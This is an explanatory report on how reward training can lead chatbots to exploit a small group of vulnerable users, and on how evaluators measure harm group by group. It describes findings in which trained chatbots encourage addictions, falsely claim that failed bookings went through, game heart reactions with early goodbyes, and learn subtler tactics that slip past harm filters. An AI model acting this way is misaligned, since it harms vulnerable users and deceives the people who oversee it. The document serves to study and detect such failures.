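In a hypothetical example, τ is 0.5 and 1% of the starting model's replies are harmful, regardless of the user. Harmful replies score 2 points higher than safe ones in a group that sends 2% of the prompts, and 2 points lower everywhere else. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a harmful reply in the group by exp(4), or about 55, raising them from 1:99 to about 55:99, and divides the odds elsewhere by the same factor.

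| | Share of prompts | Harm before | Harm after | Distance from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 2% | 1% | 35.5% | 0.99 |
| Everyone else | 98% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| Overall | 100% | 1% | 0.73% | 0.03 |

A developer who tracked only the overall harm rate would see it fall by about a quarter. The policy's overall distance from the starting model would look small, even though the policy has changed a great deal for the group. If the group sent only 0.1% of the prompts, 35.5% of the replies it received would still be harmful, but the overall rate would fall to about 0.05%. In this example, the overall rate would rise only if the group sent more than about 2.8% of the prompts.

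Some definitions of reward gaming would not cover this case. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite one that requires the policy's expected performance on the true objective to fall. In the example, average performance improves if a harmful reply is equally bad for everyone. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a rising proxy combined with falling task performance as a sign of over-optimisation, but adds that this is not an exhaustive definition. Applying either test to each slice separately would catch the problem.

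### What the result assumes

The derivation describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Wahi similarly distinguishes the behaviour a method can represent from the behaviour an optimiser finds.

To game the reward with only a small group of users, a policy first needs enough capacity to treat them differently from everyone else. The same parameters produce the replies to every user, so an update that makes the policy more likely to encourage one person to gamble may also make it more likely to encourage others. A policy that can't separate the groups has to compromise, and a large group then influences its behavior more than a small one.

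The second assumption is that the policy is trained enough. In the example, only one in 5,000 of the starting model's replies is both harmful and addressed to the group (2% × 1%). A training run that sampled 10,000 replies would contain about two of them, which may be too few for the policy to change. Training repeatedly gives the policy more chances to learn from such replies. If each round also measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, the odds of harm in the group rise 55-fold per round. The share of replies to the group that are harmful would then reach 36% after one round and about 97% after two.

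Finally, the prompt or conversation has to contain some sign of who belongs to the group. Without one, the policy must give everyone the same mixture of replies. Harmful replies then have an average reward advantage of 0.02 × 2 − 0.98 × 2, or −1.92, and their share falls to about 0.02% for everyone, including the group. A partly reliable cue has an intermediate effect. If 75% of the users who show it belong to the group, harmful replies have an average advantage of 1 point among the users who show it, and their share rises to about 7%.

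The example also assumes that harmful behavior earns more reward in the group. With a trained reward model, that depends on whether the model has learned what the group rewards, perhaps from only 2% of its data.

### Experiments with gameable users

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them through harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which doesn't need preference pairs, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped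 rising.

They did this in four environments, with about 128,000 opening situations in all:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a problem such as gambling, theft or drug use and want approval to continue.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and gets an error message that the user can't see.
- In *action-advice*, users ask whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and their later ratings depend on what they do.
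- In *political-questions*, users reveal their opinions in the way they ask a question.

When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour emerged in all four environments within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged addictions, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of harmful activities and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

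Not everyone seeking help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so for therapy-talk the researchers mixed gameable users, who did, with others who rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot behaved harmfully with them and appropriately with the rest. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank, which is what the formula for the best policy would predict.

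In one pair of conversations, a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users responded very differently to the same question depending on the user's profile. The user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days, asked whether to take a small amount to get through the week. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him he needed the drug. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised him for staying clean and challenged his belief that his job required the drug.

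The experiment is not an exact test of the formula, because KTO uses a different objective. The choice of training examples may also have increased the small group's influence. The published procedure keeps the highest-rated 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If the gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply almost a third of those examples.

### How the chatbot recognised them

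A profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually clear cue, so Williams and colleagues tested other cues and made half of the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to behave harmfully with gameable users faster than it had when their profiles mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful at first.

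In another version, users had no profiles and their opening messages gave only faint hints about who was gameable. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart in conversations with one exchange but had no trouble with two. When the opening messages were identical, it could identify gameable users only from their replies. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. This fits the third assumption above, since some of the harm spread outside the group when the cues were uncertain. The researchers expected these percentages to depend on how common gameable users were.

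Part of the measured difference could come from the language model that judged harm. For milder problems such as overeating and overspending, it classified encouragement as harmful only if its input also showed that the user was gullible. The researchers estimated that without this information, the highest possible score was about 85%. An effect of this size can't explain the difference between the two replies about methamphetamine, but it could exaggerate a smaller difference.

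### Why the benchmarks looked normal

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. One sycophancy test adds remarks such as "I think the answer is…" to quiz questions, and the other asks for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions that the user claims to like or dislike. The toxicity test has the model complete 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each. Even training with only gameable users often left these scores unchanged. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the starting model's.

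None of these prompts resembles a conversation in which a dependent user asks for permission to gamble. The benchmarks could therefore be accurate for quiz questions and still provide no information about this group of users. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not fix this.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, even when it made up most of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler behaviour that the filter missed, such as talking users out of a booking instead of lying about it. Developers therefore can't assume that a safeguard has worked just because overt harm has fallen or benchmark scores have improved.

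### Would real users give such feedback?

The main objection is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often people give it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails. They argue that a small minority of users is enough to produce the effect, and that repeatedly deploying harmful chatbots to collect real ratings would be costly and ethically difficult.

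Their argument that this can happen is reasonable. People do sometimes reward flattery, as OpenAI concluded after withdrawing its GPT-4o update. But the size of the effect in practice depends on how much more reward harmful behavior earns than harmless behavior, how clearly people reveal their vulnerability and how long the training lasts, and the simulations can't measure any of these.

### Gaming in tests with real users

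In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emoji ("Love") that users can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on Love reactions received 28% more of them.

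The chatbot also said goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people tend to add a heart at the end of a conversation and replies with "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. This is reward gaming, since ending a conversation early can earn a heart without helping the user. Repeated goodbyes were most common when the prompt was unclear. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time.

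The average results did not reveal the extra goodbyes. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which had not been trained for Love reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the real reaction rate. In the versions trained for Love reactions, the average score and the real reaction rate still rose together.

Han and colleagues also compared types of conversation. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Vulnerable people may be more common in these conversations, but the increase is not evidence of harm, because it could reflect better support, flattery or early goodbyes. The average helpfulness score fell by 16% in the most heavily trained version, but the researchers did not publish that score for each type of conversation. Those figures would show whether love reactions had increased at the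 expense of helpfulness in emotional conversations.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred the twelfth version to its predecessor more than 70% of the time, but engagement fell in the live test. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did not show the same jump. The researchers now treat such a disagreement as a warning and try to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%.

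In the other example, the chatbot often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and the reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts. Nie and colleagues collected more preference pairs to correct this bias and added Hindi examples to other stages of training. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. They made these changes together, so the result doesn't establish how much of the problem the reward model had caused. The example still shows that a serious failure in a deployed chatbot can be specific to one language.

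There is better evidence that gaming depends on the type of task than that it depends on the user's vulnerability. The evidence on tasks includes the unclear prompts, the Hindi conversations, and the reward models that made worse choices on coding questions when they had more responses to choose from. The direct evidence on vulnerability from reward training still comes from simulated users.

### When gaming spreads beyond the group

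Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned by gaming the reward carried over easily to new topics within an environment, and sometimes to a different environment. For example, a chatbot trained in the action-advice environment also lied about bookings. A policy that has learned to encourage gambling among one group of users may therefore encourage other dangerous behaviour, in which case a test limited to gambling would understate the harm.

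A small group can also affect everyone else through its ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can lead a model to give other people false information. The Love reactions raise a milder version of this concern, because users leave them on only 0.1% of replies, yet they help set the chatbot's tone for everyone. Evaluators should therefore look for changes both inside and outside the suspected group.

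### Checks that would reveal it

A direct check uses matched prompts that differ only in the cue that might reveal the group. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this design in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* to study chatbots with secret instructions from a business. One customer message said "Money is extremely tight for me right now", while its counterpart said money was not an issue. The researchers measured how often the chatbot, with and without the instructions, used the customer's situation to push the option the business wanted.

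For the nine open models they tested, an explicit instruction increased this behaviour by 10.4 percentage points more for customers under financial strain than for their counterparts. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they did not understand the subject got less of it than those who said they did, so evaluators can't assume that every apparent vulnerability has the same effect. These results concern instructions, not reward training, and do not replicate Williams and colleagues' experiment. But an evaluator can use the same calculation to compare a policy before and after training:

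targeting = (harm after − harm before, with the cue) − (harm after − harm before, without it)

In the invented example, this gives (35.5 − 1) − (0.02 − 1), or about 35.5 points. The test needs both versions of the policy, matched prompts and a way to judge harm, but no personal data, and it can be small. With 50 matched pairs, the trained policy would give about 18 harmful replies to the prompts with the cue and probably none to the others. A random sample of 50 conversations would contain only one conversation from the group on average.

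The judge should assess each reply with and without the information about the user, because encouragement that seems harmless in one context can seem dangerous in another. Clear definitions matter too. Two people who labelled 300 of the replies in Jiang and colleagues' study agreed less often about exploitation than about whether the chatbot was pushing an option.

An evaluator can look for the incentive before any policy training by using the reward model to score a harmful and a safe reply to each matched prompt. The difference between the two scores is the reward advantage of harm, which the odds formula combines with the planned value of τ to make a prediction. For methods such as KTO that use no separate reward model, the evaluator needs records of users' ratings instead. Best-of-K sampling also works before training if the starting model sometimes produces the behaviour. If 1% of its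 replies are harmful and the reward model scores them highest, the best of 64 will be harmful for about 47% of the prompts in the group.

Another useful measure is the policy's distance from the starting model in each slice. Calculating it requires the probabilities that both models give to the policy's replies, but no labels. In the example, the distance is about 100 times larger in the group than elsewhere. A large distance can also result from real improvement, so people need to read the conversations where it is highest.

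All these checks are weaker if the evaluator doesn't know which cue matters, and the experiment with favourite colours shows that the cue can be arbitrary. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations from the training distribution, including any stored information about the user. Usually only the developer has access to these conversations. Reading the policy's written reasoning is a poor substitute, because Williams and colleagues' chatbots almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

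The slice should also match the behaviour being measured. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures sycophancy only on prompts where the user signals a false belief, because averaging over all prompts would dilute the effect. More detailed feedback can also help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction, partly to make gaming easier to diagnose. For example, a rise in hearts together with shorter conversations would have pointed to the goodbye problem.

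Detecting a change in such signals takes a lot of data when they are rare. In a live test with a million prompts per version, a 2% group would send 20,000 and give about 20 Love reactions. An increase of 28% would add only five or six, well within the range of chance. Matched prompts are more practical for groups of this size, but they show only what the policy writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) goes further by testing whether conversations change people's beliefs and decisions, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

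## How is harm from a trained policy measured group by group?

To measure harm by group, researchers change only what the policy knows about the user, ask a judge to rate the same response for different users, or classify real conversations. In an OpenAI study, changing the user's name rarely produced a harmful stereotype. In another study, a judge's safety rating for health and financial advice fell from about 5 to 3 out of 7 when the judge learned that the user was highly vulnerable. These results can both be true because the first study measured harm from responses that change with the user's identity, while the second measured how much more harmful the same response is for a vulnerable user.

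### Why one group may suffer more harm

A group's members may ask riskier questions, the policy may answer them differently, or the same answer may do them more damage. The group's overall rate of harm combines all of these:

harm rate of group g = sum over all x and y of p_g(x) × π_g(y | x) × h_g(x, y)

Here p_g(x) is the share of the group's prompts that are x, and π_g(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y when someone in the group sends x. The last term, h_g(x, y), is the probability that this response harms that person.

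In an invented example, people recovering from an eating disorder ask how to lose weight in 6% of their prompts, and other users ask in 2% of theirs. The policy replies to half of these prompts with a calorie target, whichever group the user belongs to. The target harms 80% of the people in recovery who receive one, but only 5% of the other users who do. The share of all prompts that lead to harm is then 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4% for people in recovery, which is 48 times the 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05% for other users.

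Changing the user's stated identity would reveal no problem here, because the policy answers everyone alike. A judge who rated the same reply for both kinds of user could find the 16-fold difference in damage. Finding that people in recovery also ask the question three times as often would require real conversations and a classifier that could tell who was in recovery.

### Changing the user's name

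*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, examined how a user's name affects a chatbot's answers. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message of real chats, including 1.1 million English prompts from paying subscribers, and had six OpenAI models answer as if the user had a different name. They compared names typical of women and men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people.

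A language model then read pairs of responses and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. A single pair proves little, because chatbots vary their answers. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose a meaning at random for everyone, a quarter of the pairs would give the woman teaching projects and the man engineering projects, and another quarter would do the opposite. The researchers therefore calculated

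net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

which is zero in this case. They also hid from the judge which response had gone to whom. When they had revealed it, the judge called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the labels.

The net rate for gender, averaged over random prompts, was below 0.1%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% on requests to write a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

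Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in response quality by gender or race. They also found that stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before. Training a policy on rewards can therefore reduce a gap between groups as well as create one.

The results for race are less certain, because the judge agreed less closely with human raters on race than on gender. More importantly, a name is a weak hint about a person, and changing it doesn't change the prompt's topic or wording. The study can show that ChatGPT treats "Ashley" and "Anthony" alike when they send the same message, but not that women and men get equally good help with the messages they actually send.

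An explicit description of the user may matter more than a name. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a short description of the user before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered the same questions less accurately when the description indicated less education or weaker English. But people rarely tell a chatbot their level of education, and this experiment can't show what happens when they don't.

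### The same question in another dialect

People also reveal their background through the way they write. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ReDial to measure the effect of African American Language (AAL), which they call African American Vernacular English. They hired 13 AAL speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions on coding, mathematics, logic and planning. Other AAL speakers checked that the rewritten questions sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAL checked that no essential information had changed.

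The table shows the share of questions that some of the models answered correctly in late 2024:

| Model | Mainstream English | AAL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | −11.6 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% | −4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | −0.9 |

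Llama 3 8B was the only model without a statistically significant drop. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%.

About 80% of GPT-4o's drop came from planning questions, which ask how long a job takes when some steps can happen at the same time. These questions make up a fifth of the benchmark, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On everything else, the gap was about 3 points. When the prompt told GPT-4o to reason step by step, it got 66.2% of the AAL planning questions right, so it could understand many of the questions it had missed. The dialect may have made it less likely to reason this way without being told to.

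Lin and colleagues also rewrote the questions with grammar rules instead of human writers. Even the heaviest use of these rules reduced accuracy less than human rewriting did. *Rejected Dialects* relied on such rules to test reward models, so it may have understated how much accuracy the models lose on real AAL.

ReDial provides strong evidence that wording alone can make answers worse, because both versions of each question have the same correct answer. But it measures accuracy rather than harm, and a wrong answer to a logic puzzle does little damage. To measure harm, an evaluator would need matched questions on topics where the same kind of mistake could be dangerous, such as advice about a medicine.

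### Judging one response for different users

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) kept the response the same and changed the person receiving it. The researchers used a language model to draft questions from Reddit posts, then chose 48 about health and personal finance that contained no personal details. People with professional experience in these fields invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. The researchers selected 72 profiles, each with details such as age, income, family and health.

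GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing a profile. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer, first for an unknown user and then for the people in the profiles. It considered how likely and how severe any harm would be and how well the answer guarded against it. Its scores ran from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe):

| Topic and chatbot | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
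|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The three chatbots' scores differed by about half a point at most, while the drop for highly vulnerable users was about two points. The user's circumstances affected the rating much more than the choice of chatbot did. The drop shows that o3 rated the same advice as riskier for highly vulnerable users. It is not evidence that the chatbots treat vulnerable people worse, because the chatbots were not given the profiles.

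One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a bit less, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist, and it mentioned disordered eating only at the end. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in the 17-year-old in one profile, who had recently regained weight after anorexia.

Another example is less convincing. The question was what to do with a small inheritance, and the profile described a parent with an income of $18,000 and $3,500 of credit card debt. Kempermann and colleagues object that the answer first suggested putting all the money into savings while deciding, although the card charged over 20% interest and savings paid about 4%. At those rates, leaving $3,500 in savings for a month would cost about $47. The next step in the answer was to build an emergency fund and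 pay off expensive debts. The answer could have been simpler and better ordered, but it is debatable whether it was unsafe.

Such disagreements matter because Kempermann and colleagues did not validate o3's ratings against those of human experts, which they acknowledge as a fundamental limitation. Instead, they refined its instructions on a small set of examples. Those instructions allowed o3 to take a point off for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, so they may account for part of the gap. Adding a full point back would still leave the scores for highly vulnerable users 0.8 to 1.2 points below the scores without a profile. But scores for users with low vulnerability rose by less than a point, which the instructions alone could explain.

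The direction of the result for highly vulnerable users is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Doctors and financial advisers could resolve much of this uncertainty by rating a sample of the same answers for the same profiles, without being told to adjust for vulnerability.

### Do fuller prompts solve the problem?

Real users often mention something about themselves, which a chatbot could use to adapt its advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They ordered the facts either by relevance to safe advice, as judged by 10 professionals per topic, or by how likely 100 chatbot users per topic said they would be to mention them. The choice of order made no significant difference, partly because the two lists shared most of their top five facts.

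Including the five most relevant facts in the prompt narrowed the gap between ratings with and without the full profile but did not close it. For highly vulnerable users asking about finance, the gap fell from between 1.7 and 1.9 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. For health questions to Claude and Gemini, it fell from about 2.2 points to about 1.4.

The gap could narrow even if the advice stayed the same. The judge without a profile still receives the prompt, which now includes five facts about the user, and this alone could move its rating closer to the full-profile rating. The full-profile ratings are a better guide to whether the answers improved. For highly vulnerable users, they rose from about 3 to almost 4, so the extra facts apparently made the advice safer.

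The test was limited because it relied on what people said they would disclose and each conversation had only one question. A good chatbot might ask about income or health before giving advice, and one with memory might already have this information. An evaluator should also test these features, since they could help vulnerable users more than a longer first message does.

### Classifying real conversations

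Neither matched prompts nor invented profiles show how often harmful conversations happen. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot may lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming a delusion about government surveillance.
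- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each form as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four factors that might increase the risk: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations.

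Reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of a severely vulnerable user.

The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and below 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many people use Claude for programming.

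Disempowerment potential also became more common as the user's vulnerability increased. This is the closest the study comes to comparing groups of people, but it doesn't show that vulnerability caused the difference. People in crisis bring different problems to a chatbot. The same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the risk, so signs of distress could have made it judge the replies more harshly. The model could also recognise vulnerability only in users who revealed it in that conversation.

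Opus also checked conversations for signs of actual harm, as well as potential harm. It found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it (reality distortion) in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it (action distortion) in 0.018%. Some users who regretted a message said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people can be harmed without realising it or without telling the chatbot. But when events are this rare, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations could inflate the figures considerably.

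To check the classifier, one person labelled only 50 English conversations, giving 350 ratings in all. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and was within one level on 96%. An error of one level can still matter, because the line between mild and moderate decides whether a conversation counts in many of the results. In a separate check, the initial screening removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one form or factor. The study is good evidence that these conversations occur and that personal topics carry more risk, but its percentages are rough estimates.

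### When users approve of risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs of actual action distortion or value judgement distortion. The classifier often counted regret as a sign of these distortions, so the low approval partly follows from the definition. Most users who adopted false beliefs kept believing them and had no reason to complain. The result for value judgements deserves little weight because the researchers found no confirmed cases on which to test that classifier.

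Thumbs ratings may therefore reflect some harms that people notice, such as a message they wish they hadn't sent, but miss others. If a developer used the ratings directly as a reward, training could favour conversations that mislead people. The higher approval doesn't prove that users liked the risky parts, since they rated whole conversations and might have preferred a safer reply if they had seen one. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them. The published comparison doesn't separate vulnerable users from others, so it can't show whether a policy trained on the ratings would target that group, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

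A reward model trained on other data may favour different responses than raw ratings do. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to choose among them. The share of disempowering responses changed little when the model had more responses to choose from. The reward model therefore did not appear to encourage the behaviour or reliably discourage it. The language model that classified the responses was inconsistent, so a small effect in either direction could have been missed.

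### Reporting results by group

System cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, are a natural place to report these results. Eloundou and colleagues note that OpenAI's system cards had covered some differences between demographic groups by 2024, including how accurately a model recognised speech and whether it attributed sensitive traits to people. Speech recognition accuracy is a result about users, because someone whose speech the model misunderstands gets worse service.

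Other "bias" results concern the people described in a text. A good score on BBQ, for example, is weak evidence that the model won't give dangerous diet advice to a user with an eating disorder.

For each group, a useful report would give the harm rate with its uncertainty, the number of prompts or conversations, and the judge's agreement with human experts. It would also state whether the model's input indicated the user's group. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a gap arose because the model responded differently to different groups or because the same response was riskier for some of them.

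## How can slices be chosen without demographic data?

Evaluators without demographic data can name slices from what they know about the task, estimate group membership from the text, search the model's errors for patterns, or optimise worst-case performance without naming any slice. Methods that need less prior knowledge can reveal failures nobody expected, but they raise more false alarms and their results are harder to explain.

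### Naming slices in advance

The simplest approach is to choose slices based on what people will use the policy for, which mistakes would do the most damage, and how the reward model is likely to fail. Suppose a developer is building a chatbot for a pharmacy. Most customers may ask about opening hours, but a wrong answer about a dose is far more dangerous, so dose questions deserve their own slice however rare they are. If the developer suspects that the reward model favours long answers, the evaluator can add a slice of pairs in which people preferred the shorter one. The evaluator should settle the rules that define the slices before seeing any scores, because otherwise it is easy to pick slices that make a model look good.

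An evaluator who doesn't know what people ask can start by sorting the prompts by topic. Jung and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each prompt in their LMArena data. They turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings were close together, and then grouped them into 400 clusters. Another language model arranged the clusters into broader categories, but people had to move 13% of the clusters and add some categories by hand.

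More clusters give more specific topics but leave fewer judgements in each. With 400 clusters, the average cluster has about 340 judgements, with about 13 involving each of the 53 chatbots. The researchers also repeated the process with between 100 and 600 clusters and identified the topics where the chatbots' ranking differed most and least from the overall ranking. For 86% of prompts, the runs agreed on which of these two kinds of topic the prompt belonged to.

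Someone also has to read the prompts in each cluster. More than 1,000 of the LMArena prompts were just greetings, and 205 asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry". Voters still picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, so a slice of greetings would mostly measure arbitrary choices.

Named slices miss whatever nobody thought of, such as the chest drains in the X-ray study. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, argue that features chosen in advance can miss failures specific to one reward model. They used the reward model to guide the search for failures. A language model wrote a good response piece by piece, choosing likely continuations that lowered the reward. Changing responses at random or by named features found bad responses that the reward model scored too high, but did poorly at finding good responses that it scored too low. Their method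 produces individual failures, so an evaluator would still have to look for what those failures have in common.

### Reading proxies from the text

Language, dialect and names can serve as proxies for a demographic group. The evaluator labels each prompt using a language detector, dialect classifier or list of names, then compares results on the flagged prompts with results on the rest. The main problem is that some labels are wrong.

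Suppose a test set has 1,000 preference pairs, 200 of them from one group. The reward model is 70% accurate on that group's pairs and 90% accurate on the rest, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. A classifier correctly flags 80% of the group's pairs (160) and wrongly flags 10% of the others (80).

| | Pairs from the group | Other pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 76.7% |
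| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 88.9% |

The measured gap is only 12.3 points, because each row mixes the two populations. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to whether the reward model ranks a pair correctly, then

measured gap = true gap × (group's share of flagged pairs − group's share of other pairs)

In the example, this is 20 × (66.7% − 5.3%), or 12.3 points. The difference in brackets can't exceed 100%, so misclassification of this kind can shrink a gap but not widen it. The effect is much stronger for rare groups. If the group supplied only 20 of the 1,000 pairs, the same classifier would flag 16 of those 20 and 98 pairs from outside the group, and the measured gap would fall to 2.7 points.

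The formula fails when the classifier and the reward model tend to make errors on the same texts. Suppose the 80 wrongly flagged pairs contain many typing errors, and the reward model gets only half of them right. If its overall accuracy for each population stays the same, the measured gap grows to about 30 points. Even if the reward model were 90% accurate for both populations, these 80 pairs would produce a measured gap of 17.5 points when the true gap is zero. The measured gap can also be too small, for example if the classifier misses the members of the group for whom the reward model is least accurate.

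A smaller sample in which people state their own group can help with both problems. The evaluator can use it to estimate the two shares in the formula, then divide the measured gap by their difference (12.3 / 0.614 = 20). The sample also shows whether the reward model is less accurate on texts that the classifier mislabels. If it is, this correction isn't valid. Without such a sample, the evaluator should describe the result as applying to prompts with a high dialect score, not to speakers of the dialect.

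### Privacy and consent

Guessing an attribute creates information that people may have chosen not to give. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash hasn't agreed to let a program estimate their ethnicity or sexual orientation. A correct guess can be more harmful than a wrong one if it reaches an employer or a hostile relative.

Choi and colleagues describe reward models that receive demographic attributes as input, either from records and classifiers or from a language model that infers them from the prompt. A wrongly inferred attribute can then change which response gets the higher score, whereas it only distorts a statistic when evaluators use it just to sort test results. Using inferred attributes as input to a reward model therefore needs a stronger justification and clearer consent.

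Evaluators can often avoid guessing real users' attributes by writing matched prompts, using slices based on the text alone, or recruiting volunteers who state their attributes and agree to this use. Volunteers may differ from people who would refuse, so their results may not apply to everyone. If an evaluation requires inferred attributes, the developer can keep them out of user profiles, publish only totals for reasonably large groups, and delete the individual labels afterwards. These steps reduce the risk of exposure but don't replace consent.

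### Searching the errors for patterns

Slice discovery needs a set of examples and a record of which ones the model got wrong, but no list of attributes. The evaluator turns each example into a vector and groups examples that are close together. One simple way to focus the search on failures is to include the errors in the distance between examples i and j:

distance² = |vᵢ − vⱼ|² + λ(eᵢ − eⱼ)²

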